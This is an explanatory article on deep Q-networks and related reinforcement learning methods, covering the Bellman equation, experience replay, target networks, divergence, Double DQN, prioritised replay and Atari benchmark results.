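# Deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization: results in Atari games and continuous control, and their limits

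## What is deep reinforcement learning, and why was it tested on Atari and simulated robots?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical signal of how well it is doing. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, to make the decisions. Two of its best-known algorithms are deep Q-networks (DQN), introduced by DeepMind in 2013, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), published by OpenAI in 2017. DQN became known for playing Atari video games from the images on the screen, and PPO for controlling simulated and then real robots. Both also gained a reputation for needing enormous amounts of practice and for giving results that other researchers struggle to reproduce.

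The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Most tasks come in episodes. A game of Pong, for example, runs until one side wins, and then the environment resets. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, and the agent often observes only part of it. A single image, or frame, from Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, therefore defines the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, though in practice its network receives only the last four frames.

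### Returns, values and the Bellman equation

The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counted less. A discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, sets how much less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an agent can go left, which brings rewards of 0, 0 and then 10 before the episode ends, or right, which brings 5 at once and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return for left is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so left is better. With γ = 0.5, the return for left is 2.5, so right is better. The discount factor is therefore part of the task, and changing it can change which action is best.

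A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, and the Q-value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour there. If the agent above chooses between left and right by tossing a coin (with γ = 0.9), the value of the state is (8.1 + 5) / 2 = 6.55, so left has an advantage of +1.55 and right has an advantage of −1.55.

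DQN works with optimal Q-values, written Q*, which assume that the agent acts as well as possible after its first action. They obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a the action, r the reward that follows, s′ the next state and a′ any action available there; the symbol 𝔼 means the average over whatever chance is involved. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state it leads to. In the example, one step to the left the best available Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same figure as before. (Terminology varies: Ghasemi, Moosavi and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, attach the name to the definitions of the value functions themselves.)

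The equation also gives a way to learn the Q-values. The procedure starts with arbitrary guesses for all of them, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the other guesses. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. With a separate table entry for every state and action, this procedure converges to the true Q*. An Atari game has too many possible states for such a table, because even the console's 128 bytes of working memory can hold 2^1024 different patterns, a number with 309 digits. A neural network instead computes Q-values from the screen, so what it learns about one situation carries over to similar ones.

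Q-learning, the method behind DQN, learns Q-values and derives its policy from them by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state. PPO belongs to a family of methods that instead adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out well. PPO also trains a value estimate to judge how well an action turned out, which makes it an "actor-critic" method, with the policy as actor and the value estimate as critic.

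The two algorithms also differ in what data they can use. Q-learning is off-policy. It learns about the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, while the agent behaves somewhat differently, for instance by choosing at random one time in ten to keep exploring. It can therefore learn from data that older versions of the agent gathered. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from data that the current policy has just collected and needs new data after each round of updates.

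Deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization are both model-free, meaning they learn from the results of their actions without building a predictor of how the environment will respond. A model-based method has such a predictor, either learned or given, and can use it to simulate actions before taking one.

### TD-Gammon and the trouble with neural networks

Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained a neural network this way to play backgammon two decades before 2013, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the method. The network scored every legal move for both sides and played the one it rated highest. After each move, the algorithm shifted the network's estimate for the earlier position towards its estimate for the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Given only the raw board, a network with 40 hidden units (the intermediate nodes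 between input and output) reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. That matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used built-in expert concepts. Adding those concepts to the self-taught network's input made it much stronger, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The match results support near-parity with the best humans rather than the superhuman play that Mnih and colleagues describe, although Kit Woolsey, one of the top players of the day, rated the program's positional judgement well above his own.

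Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to think that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro himself gave reasons for thinking so. Dice push the program into positions it would never have chosen, help to bring even random games to an end, and make the value of a position change smoothly from one position to the next. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair trained networks without reinforcement learning. They added random noise to a network's weights, played the altered network against the original, and moved the original slightly towards the altered one if the altered one won. Their best networks won 40 to 45% of games against Pubeval, a benchmark program, which they judged about equal to Tesauro's 1992 results. They attributed TD-Gammon's success to the nature of backgammon and to self-play.

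That comparison did not hold up. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, ran his 1992 networks against the same benchmark, and the one closest in design to Pollack and Blair's won almost 56% of its games. He estimated that the gap between the two networks was about as large as that between an average player and a world-class one. The learning algorithm therefore mattered, but both sides agreed that backgammon is unusually well suited to learning by self-play, so it was unclear whether the approach would work on other problems.

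There were also general reasons to doubt it. Mnih and colleagues list several ways in which reinforcement learning breaks the assumptions that make neural networks trainable:

- Ordinary training assumes independent examples, whereas successive frames of a game are almost identical.
- The data change as the agent changes. If the agent comes to prefer moving left, its training data fill up with situations from the left side of the screen, and if the preference flips, so do the data. Feedback of this kind can trap the network in a poor policy or make its estimates diverge.
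- Rewards are often sparse, and they can arrive thousands of steps after the actions that earned them. Discounting makes this worse: at γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 1,000 steps later contributes about 0.00004 of a point to the return.

Bootstrapping is another problem because the targets depend on the same weights that training is changing. Theorists had shown that Q-learning with a nonlinear function such as a neural network could diverge, and most researchers had gone back to linear functions, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. To address the correlated and shifting data, DQN used experience replay, which trains the network on random samples of stored past experience.

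### Two test beds

The retreat to linear functions shows in the first agents to play Atari games on the platform that DQN later used. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wrapped an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that any of its games became a reinforcement learning problem. The observation is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide, the game produces 60 frames a second, and the reward is the change in score. The joystick and its button allow 18 actions, and the seven games in the first DQN paper needed between 4 and 18 of them. (An agent usually decides only every fourth frame or so, hence the distinction between a frame, one image, and a step, one decision.)

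Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied, interesting tasks designed by people outside AI research, since researchers tend to build tests that suit their own methods. Atari had more than 500 commercial games, all written for people. The games could also run at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times normal speed. The team's linear agents relied on hand-designed descriptions of the screen, such as which colours appeared where. These agents beat trivial strategies like holding down a single button in 40 of 55 games, but made no progress in others, notably Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that seems to need long-range planning.

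The same paper shows how much a model of the game can help. The emulator can save and restore its state, so a search program can try out sequences of moves before choosing one. On the game Asterix, such a search scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning agent. But the search took around 15 seconds per decision, while the agent acts 12 times a second in the game. A trained network chooses an action almost at once, which is a large part of its appeal.

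The robot tasks reached most researchers through OpenAI Gym, a software package that put many environments behind one interface. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection that includes Atari games and two- and three-dimensional robots that run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The package's successor, Gymnasium, has eleven of these MuJoCo tasks. One of the simpler ones is Hopper, a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. According to the *Hopper* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, the agent receives 11 numbers for the positions and speeds of the body parts and sends back 3, the torques to apply at the joints. It earns reward for moving forward and a fixed bonus for every step it stays up, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the figure falls or after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated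 time.

Humanoid, which looks the hardest of the set, has 348 input numbers and 17 torques. By default, the figure earns 5 points for each step it remains upright and 1.25 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page. Standing for a whole episode therefore earns about 5,000 points, and walking at one metre per second adds only 1,250, so most of a respectable score comes from staying upright.

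Simulation suits trial and error because gathering experience takes very little effort, as Tesauro had already noted about backgammon. But an algorithm can also easily reach a good score in simulation by using more computation. Brockman and colleagues wanted researchers to report how quickly an algorithm learns as well as its final score, because comparing final scores alone can end up measuring how much computation each researcher used. The MuJoCo tasks have since become much less challenging. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* post, the newer algorithms TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of them.

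Atari games and simulated robots need different methods because their actions differ in kind. DQN's network has one output for each possible action, and the agent picks the action with the largest output. This works for 18 joystick positions, but a torque can take any value in a range, so the network cannot have an output for each one. Limiting each torque to three levels (full one way, off, full the other way) would give the 17-joint humanoid 3^17 combinations, about 129 million outputs, and still only crude control. A policy network avoids the search for a maximum. It can output a mean and a spread for each joint, which takes only 17 means for the humanoid, and the agent then draws its torques from those distributions. Plain DQN cannot handle continuous actions, but TD3 and SAC can still use Q-values by training a second network to propose the action.

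### Scoring against a human

Atari scores are hard to compare, since a good result is 20 points in Pong and many thousands in Seaquest. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give as:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Game scores can be converted to a scale on which random play is 0% and the reference human is 100%. In the 2013 paper, DQN averaged 168 points on Breakout, where random play scored 1.2 and an expert human scored 31. Its converted score is therefore (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2), or about 560%. On Seaquest, DQN averaged 1,705 points, compared with 110 for random play and 28,010 for the human, which converts to about 6%.

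Human-normalised scores depend heavily on which human is the reference. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, who averaged 156 points on Seaquest, while their random agent got 108. Against that baseline, DQN's score of 1,705 is more than 3,300%. The 2015 DQN paper used a professional games tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalises with a fixed table in which a professional player scores 14.6 on Pong, whereas the expert in the 2013 DQN paper scored −3. Switching to that table cuts the 2013 agent's Pong score from about 232% to 115%. Fixed references make papers comparable with each other, but they are a weaker guide to human ability. People often play for something other than points, as Bellemare and colleagues noted, and they already know a great deal about the world that the agent has to learn from scratch.

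Averaging over games also distorts the results, since a few very high percentages can outweigh the rest. The seven DQN scores from 2013 have a mean of 143%, which suggests superhuman play, but a median of 53%.

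## How does a deep Q-network learn to play from the screen?

For the 2013 scores, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the seven games, with the same design and settings apart from one small change for Space Invaders. Each network began with random weights and received only the screen, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions.

### From the screen to Q-values

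A raw Atari frame contains 100,800 numbers, three for each pixel. The program turns the frame grey, shrinks it to 110 × 84 and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area, which leaves 7,056 numbers. The crop was needed because the team's software for running convolutions on graphics chips required square images. Dropping the colour makes the task a little harder, because many Atari games give each type of object its own colour. Earlier linear agents received each colour as a separate input, which nearly labelled the objects for them, whereas DQN had to learn to distinguish them.

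The program then stacks the last four frames the agent saw to capture movement. The agent sees only every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between, so the stack spans about a fifth of a second of play. Skipping frames lets the agent play roughly four times as many games for the same computation. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink in time with the skipping and become invisible, so the agent looked at every third frame instead.

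The stack goes into a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. Its filters are small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. A filter that responds to a ball therefore responds to it anywhere on the screen. The 2013 network has four layers of weights:

- 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moving four pixels at a time, turn the stack into 16 maps of 20 × 20 numbers.
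- 32 filters of 4 × 4, moving two positions at a time, turn those into 32 maps of 9 × 9.
- 256 hidden units each take a weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers in those maps.
- The output layer has one unit for each action, and its value is the predicted Q-value of that action.

After each of the first three layers, the network sets negative numbers to zero, which makes it nonlinear.

The network has about 680,000 weights, 98% of them leading into the 256 hidden units, but it has to evaluate far more situations than that. Marlos Machado, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, estimates that Breakout alone has 10^9 to 10^11 states, and storing 32 bits for each could take 400 gigabytes. Similar screens therefore have to share weights, so correcting one screen's value also changes the values of others.

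Some earlier designs fed the action into the network along with the state, so the network had to run once for every action. A deep Q-network has one output per action, so a single run gives all the Q-values for a state. The agent needs every action's Q-value both to choose an action and to compute a training target.

### One step of training

Playing and learning happen together. At each step, the 2013 algorithm does the following:

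1. It chooses an action. With probability ε (epsilon) the action is random, and otherwise it is the one with the highest Q-value. This rule is called epsilon-greedy. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then left it there, so the agent starts out playing at random and never stops exploring.
2. It runs the emulator with that action and observes the reward and the next screen.
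3. It stores the transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
4. It draws 32 stored transitions at random.
5. For each of them it computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
6. It adjusts the network's weights slightly so that its 32 predictions move towards the 32 targets.

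The last two steps amount to reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here θ stands for the weights being trained, θ⁻ for the weights used to compute the target y, and 𝔼 for the average over the sampled transitions. If the game ended with this transition, y is just r. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. It treats y as a fixed number, even though y also came from a network.

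Suppose a game has three actions, the agent has just earned a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. For the next screen, the network gives Q-values of 2.0, 3.5 and 3.1. The target is then

$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 3.5 = 4.465$$

If the network predicted 4.0 for the action the agent took, the error is 0.465 and the squared error is about 0.216. The gradient step raises the prediction slightly. The other two actions get no target, because the agent did not try them. If the game had ended at that moment, the target would have been 1 and the error −3.0, and the step would have lowered the prediction.

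Only the reward of 1 in that target comes from the game. The other 3.465 is the network's own estimate, and such estimates are arbitrary at the start of training. As training continues, information from rewards and the ends of games spreads backwards to the estimates for earlier states.

The reward in this calculation is always −1, 0 or 1, because during training Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive score change with 1 and every negative one with −1. Score changes differ greatly in size between games, and without this clipping the errors and weight changes would too. Clipping let the team use one learning rate (the setting that controls how far each gradient step moves the weights) on all seven games. However, it also removes the difference between large and small rewards, so an agent trained this way would choose hitting two 10-point targets over hitting one 200-point target. The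 team still measured its results in real points.

Clipping also means that no true Q-value can exceed 100, the return of an agent that earns 1 at every step forever (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100). Any prediction above 100 must therefore be wrong, which gives a simple test for whether the predicted values have diverged.

### Why the values can run out of control

Because DQN bootstraps, its targets change as the network learns. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such methods can diverge because they typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

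The example above shows how this can go wrong. Two consecutive screens look almost the same, so a step that raises the prediction for one tends to raise it for the other. In the extreme case, both rise by the same amount. When the prediction goes from 4.0 to 4.1, the best Q-value on the next screen goes from 3.5 to 3.6. The target then moves from 4.465 to 4.564, so the error only falls from 0.465 to 0.464. The prediction would have to reach 50.5 to match its target.

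In that case the discount factor eventually stops the climb, but sometimes nothing does. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with an example by the theorists John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. It has two states, A and B, and A always leads to B. All rewards are zero, so both values should be zero. The estimator has a single weight w, and it values A at w and B at 2w. An update to A compares the prediction w with the target γ × 2w, so the weight changes in proportion to

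$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With γ = 0.99, the error is 0.98w, so each update pushes any nonzero weight further from zero. If an update moves the weight by a tenth of the error, w grows by 9.8% each time. Starting from 1, it exceeds 11,000 after 100 updates.

The blow-up needs three ingredients, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning:

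- **Function approximation.** A and B share a weight, so raising the value of A raises the value of B by twice as much. With a separate table entry for each state, an update to A would leave B alone.
- **Bootstrapping.** The target for A contains the estimate for B. If the algorithm instead waited for the actual return, the target would be zero and w would shrink.
- **Off-policy data.** The updates here go only to A. An agent that followed the real course of events would spend several steps in B for each visit to A, and the updates to B would pull w back to zero.

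Updating both states equally often is not enough, because the weight still diverges when γ is close to 1.

DQN has all three ingredients: a neural network, a target that contains its own estimates, and a memory of transitions from older policies. The danger exists even without a deep network. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the classic demonstration is a small, carefully constructed problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995, using only a linear estimator.

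Convergence can sometimes be proved when one of the ingredients is missing. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that bootstrapping with a linear estimator converges if the data come from following the process itself. They also showed that if states are sampled with any other frequencies, there is some problem and linear estimator for which the algorithm diverges, and that a nonlinear estimator can diverge even when the sampling is right. They acknowledged that their nonlinear estimator was contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could fail in the same way. These results also concern estimating the values of a fixed policy, which is simpler than DQN's task because DQN's policy changes whenever its Q-values do.

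In 2013, there was good reason to expect training to diverge, but no proof that it would or wouldn't. Mnih and colleagues reported that none of their experiments diverged. To monitor training, they tracked the average of the highest predicted Q-value over a fixed set of screens, which rose smoothly even while the game scores fluctuated. The predictions also made sense in places. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell once the enemy had gone. The smooth rise is evidence of stable training, but the Q-values can still be too high, a problem that later versions of DQN tried to correct.

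### What experience replay repairs

Long-Ji Lin used experience replay with a small neural network in the early 1990s, about twenty years before DeepMind adopted it. Kumaran and Hassabis liken it to how the hippocampus, a part of the brain, rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest.

Replay makes better use of each experience. The 2013 algorithm samples 32 transitions at every step, and once the memory is full, a transition stays there for about a million steps. The network therefore trains on each transition about 32 times on average, whereas plain Q-learning would use it only once.

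Sampling at random from the memory also reduces the correlation between training examples. Thirty-two consecutive steps cover only about two seconds of play, whereas 32 random draws come from many different episodes and positions, so their errors are less likely to push the weights in the same direction.

The memory also slows the feedback between the policy and its training data. When the policy changes, the newest transitions are only a small part of the memory, which still contains play by many earlier versions of the agent.

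Storing a million small grey frames at one byte per pixel takes about 7 gigabytes of memory. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that their replay memory samples important transitions no more often than unimportant ones, and that it always overwrites the oldest transitions, however useful. They suggested favouring the transitions the network could learn most from, an idea that later became prioritised replay.

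Replay leaves the deadly triad in place and in one respect makes it worse. Old transitions come from old policies, so replay makes the data more off-policy, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. Learning from them is also why Mnih and colleagues needed an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

### What the target network repairs

The 2013 paper is inconsistent about which weights compute the targets. Its loss function uses the weights from the previous iteration, but its algorithm listing uses the current ones, so every gradient step can change the next target. The version that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 added a second copy of the network to compute the targets. The algorithm updates this copy to the current weights every 10,000 weight updates and keeps it fixed in between.

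In the worked example, the frozen copy keeps giving 3.5 for the next screen, so the target stays at 4.465 while the prediction rises toward it. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a second network helps by temporarily separating the predictions from the targets, which would change together at each update if there were only one network.

Between copies, DQN is doing something close to ordinary supervised learning, with fixed targets for any given transition. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse it as two nested loops. The inner loop fits the network to the frozen targets, and each pass of the outer loop replaces the targets with better ones. If the fit were perfect, each outer pass would apply the Bellman equation once to all the Q-values. For a table of Q-values, they show that the error obeys

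$$E_{n+1} \le \gamma E_n + \eta_n$$

on average, where E is the distance from the true Q-values after a given number of copies and η is the error left by the inner loop. Each copy shrinks the old error by the factor γ and adds a new one from imperfect fitting.

A short copying period leaves a large fitting error, while a long one wastes time. Except where the network generalizes between similar screens, a reward's effect on the value estimates spreads back only one step per copy. At 10,000 updates per copy, a reward 100 steps away would take a million updates to affect the estimate for the present state. In experiments on Lunar Lander (a simple landing game) and a small grid world, Weissmann and colleagues found that short periods sometimes failed completely, medium ones learned fast and then levelled off, and long ones learned slowly but succeeded.

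They also proved that no fixed period between copies is best when the values are stored in a table. Early on, when the values are badly wrong, a rough fit is good enough, but near the solution the fitting errors dominate. The period should therefore grow by a constant percentage at each copy, about 0.7% at γ = 0.99, so that it doubles roughly every 100 copies. In theory, this saves only a logarithmic factor in data, but training also became noticeably steadier in their experiments.

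A target network can slow divergence without preventing it, as van Hasselt and colleagues observe. In the two-state example, the weight w can rise to at most 1.98 times its old value while the target is frozen. Copying w to the target then allows another factor of 1.98, so ten full rounds multiply the weight by more than 900.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, shows that linear Q-learning with sufficiently small steps converges for every sufficiently long copying period, provided that fitting the targets completely before each copy would lead to a stable result. The two-state example fails that condition because each complete fit makes the weight larger. Earlier proofs covered only tables or the evaluation of a fixed policy, or they changed the algorithm, for example by limiting how large the values could become. Lee's result leaves the algorithm unchanged,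 but it applies to linear estimators. None of these results guarantees that DQN will converge as people run it on Atari, and Lee describes the theoretical explanation of target networks as still incomplete.

### The 2015 ablation

The 2015 agent also had a larger network, with three convolutional layers (of 32, 64 and 64 filters) and 512 hidden units, or about 1.7 million weights. It trained for 50 million frames instead of 10 million, and on 49 games instead of seven. Because all of this changed at once, we cannot tell how much the target network contributed by comparing the 2013 and 2015 scores.

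DeepMind therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one adds. The team trained the 2015 agent on five games with replay on or off and with or without the target network. Course slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
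| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay or a target network, the agent learned almost nothing in Breakout, where random play scores 1.2. Replay accounts for most of the gain in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, where replay alone reached 76 to 83% of the score with both. This fits the 2013 results, which came from an agent with replay but no target network. In Seaquest, the target network alone scored higher than replay alone, and using both scored almost three times as much as the target network alone.

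The differences are large enough to support the main conclusion, but the exact numbers are less reliable. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full run, and the team tried three learning rates. The score is the highest average from evaluations every 250,000 frames, so it shows an agent's peak performance. DeepMind had chosen the other settings through an informal search with the complete system, partly on three of these same games, so they may suit the stripped-down agents less well. Later researchers have also found ways to train without either technique.

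### How often the values run away in practice

The ablation measured scores, so it does not show whether the weaker agents failed because their Q-values diverged. To check the values directly, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three runs each, for about 20 million frames per run. They counted how often a Q-value went above 100 or below −100, the limits set by reward clipping, and called this soft divergence.

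No run diverged without limit. Q-values often rose above a million early in training and then fell back below 100. In the two-state example, when van Hasselt and colleagues gave the estimator a second adjustable number, its values also grew at first and then settled at the correct answer of zero. Unbounded divergence seems to be rare for networks of the size they tested.

Soft divergence was common, however, and it depended on each part of the triad. When the targets came from the network being trained, 61% of runs exceeded the limit. Runs that used a target network were the most stable. A variant that corrected for overestimation but still took its values from the network being trained fell in between, at 33%. Adding up the rewards from several steps before using an estimate weakens the bootstrapping. Without a target network, this reduced soft divergence from 94% of runs with one-step targets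 to 21% with ten-step targets. Prioritised replay, which skews the data further from what the current policy would produce, raised the rate from 52% to 77%.

Without a target network, the rate of instability rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, reasoning that a more flexible network behaves more like a table. The larger networks still played better.

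Runs with unrealistic Q-values generally played worse, but some with values around 1,000 still scored reasonably well. An agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it can play well with values that are far too high as long as they rank the actions correctly.

Of the 336 combinations, the one with the highest median score across games had no target network. It used ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. Some of its lead may be luck, because it was picked from many candidates after a fairly short training run. The result suggests that a target network is one of several ways to keep the value estimates stable, and that bootstrapping less can have much of the same effect.

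## How well did DQN and its successors play Atari?

The first deep Q-network beat earlier learning programs on nearly every game DeepMind tried, but its results against people were mixed. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues compared it with two linear agents, the best learning programs of the time, and with an expert human's median score after about two hours on each game. These are the average points on the three games where DQN compared best with the human and the three where it compared worst:

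| Game | Random play | Better linear agent | DQN | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

On the seventh game, Beam Rider, DQN scored 4,092 and the human scored 7,456. DQN beat both linear agents on all seven games, but Mnih and colleagues claim only six wins over earlier methods because of Space Invaders. On that game, HNeat, a method that evolves networks instead of training them, scored 1,720 in its best game, and DQN scored 1,075 in its best. HNeat's networks always made the same moves and relied on finding one fixed sequence that exploited the game. DQN had to play with one random action in twenty, so the loss matters less than it seems to. Mnih and colleagues attribute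 the poor results on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for a long-term strategy.

The 2015 agent, which had a larger network and a target network, did much better. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reprints the full list of scores, which has a median of 93.5%. Each agent made 50 million decisions, or 200 million emulator frames at four frames per decision, about 38 days of continuous play.

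DQN's highest converted score on that list is about 2,540%, on Video Pinball. The tester scored only 6% more points than random play, so the gap between them, which counts as 100%, is tiny. DQN's 1,327% on Breakout is more impressive. The agent learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall, so that the ball bounced behind the wall and knocked out bricks from the back. The network's predicted value rose from about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the ball broke through, so it rose before the agent earned the points. Kumaran and Hassabis call this strategy surprisingly far-sighted. It is also easy to reach by small improvements, because every brick on the way to the tunnel earns a point.

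### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored 0, the same as random play, while the human tester scored 4,367. The first points in the game come from a key. To get it, the player has to go down two ladders, cross the screen and a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016, *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*). DQN has to find this route through random moves.

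Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, illustrate the difficulty of finding rare rewards with a toy problem. Each of n states has a right action and a wrong one. The wrong action ends the episode, and the only reward comes at the end of the sequence. Random play reaches it with probability 2^−n, which is about one in a million for 20 states and one in 10^15 for 50. Random play has a better chance of reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge because many routes lead to it, but the chance still shrinks quickly as the routes get longer.

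Until the agent first reaches the key, every reward in its memory is 0. The targets then contain only the network's own estimates, and nothing in the data favours one action over another. As Hosu and Rebedea point out, the agent is also not penalized for standing still, whereas in Pong or Breakout an idle player soon loses points or the game.

To test the explanation, they saved 100 positions from a human's game and started each training episode from one of them, so that random play could reach some rewards. DQN then scored well above both random play and earlier agents. They also tested the agent from these saved positions, so its scores are not comparable with those of agents that start at the beginning. Still, the result suggests that DQN could learn parts of the game once it had found some rewards.

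### Double DQN and overestimated values

The other early improvements dealt with how DQN learns from the rewards it does find. One problem is that its training target uses the highest of the estimated action values, which tends to be an overestimate. Suppose four actions are all truly worth 10, and the target network estimates them at 9.2, 10.9, 10.1 and 9.8. These estimates are right on average, but DQN takes the largest, 10.9, and so overstates the value by 0.9.

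If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overstatement with m equally good actions is

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

which gives 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for the Atari joystick's 18. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states, and each of them adds its own. If every state in a long game added 0.89, the total at γ = 0.99 would approach 89, although clipped rewards limit true values to 100.

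Double DQN uses one network to choose the action and the other to value it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

In the example, suppose the network in training (weights θ) estimates the four actions at 9.8, 9.9, 10.6 and 9.7. It picks the third action, which the target network (weights θ⁻) values at 10.1, so the error is only 0.1. If the two networks' errors were independent, they would cancel out on average. But the target network is an old copy of the network in training, so their errors are related, and right after each copy the two networks are identical. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the correction as partial.

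Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its trained policies earned, and found that DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew enormously. Double DQN, with the settings tuned for DQN and no other change, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and Montezuma's Revenge stayed at 0.

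### Prioritised replay

Instead of sampling the replay memory uniformly, Schaul and colleagues draw a transition more often the larger its error was when the network last trained on it. The probability of drawing transition i is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

where p is the size of the error plus a small constant, and α sets how strongly errors matter. At α = 0, sampling is uniform. At α = 0.6, the value they used, a transition with an error of 1 comes up about four times as often as one with an error of 0.1.

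The algorithm samples transitions at random, favoring those with larger errors, to avoid two problems with always replaying the largest error. Because the algorithm updates an error only when it replays the transition, a transition with a small error on its first visit might never be replayed. Random noise in the rewards would also cause some transitions to be replayed repeatedly. New transitions get the highest priority, so the network is likely to see them soon. The skewed sampling biases the value estimates, and the algorithm compensates by taking smaller steps on transitions that it samples too often.

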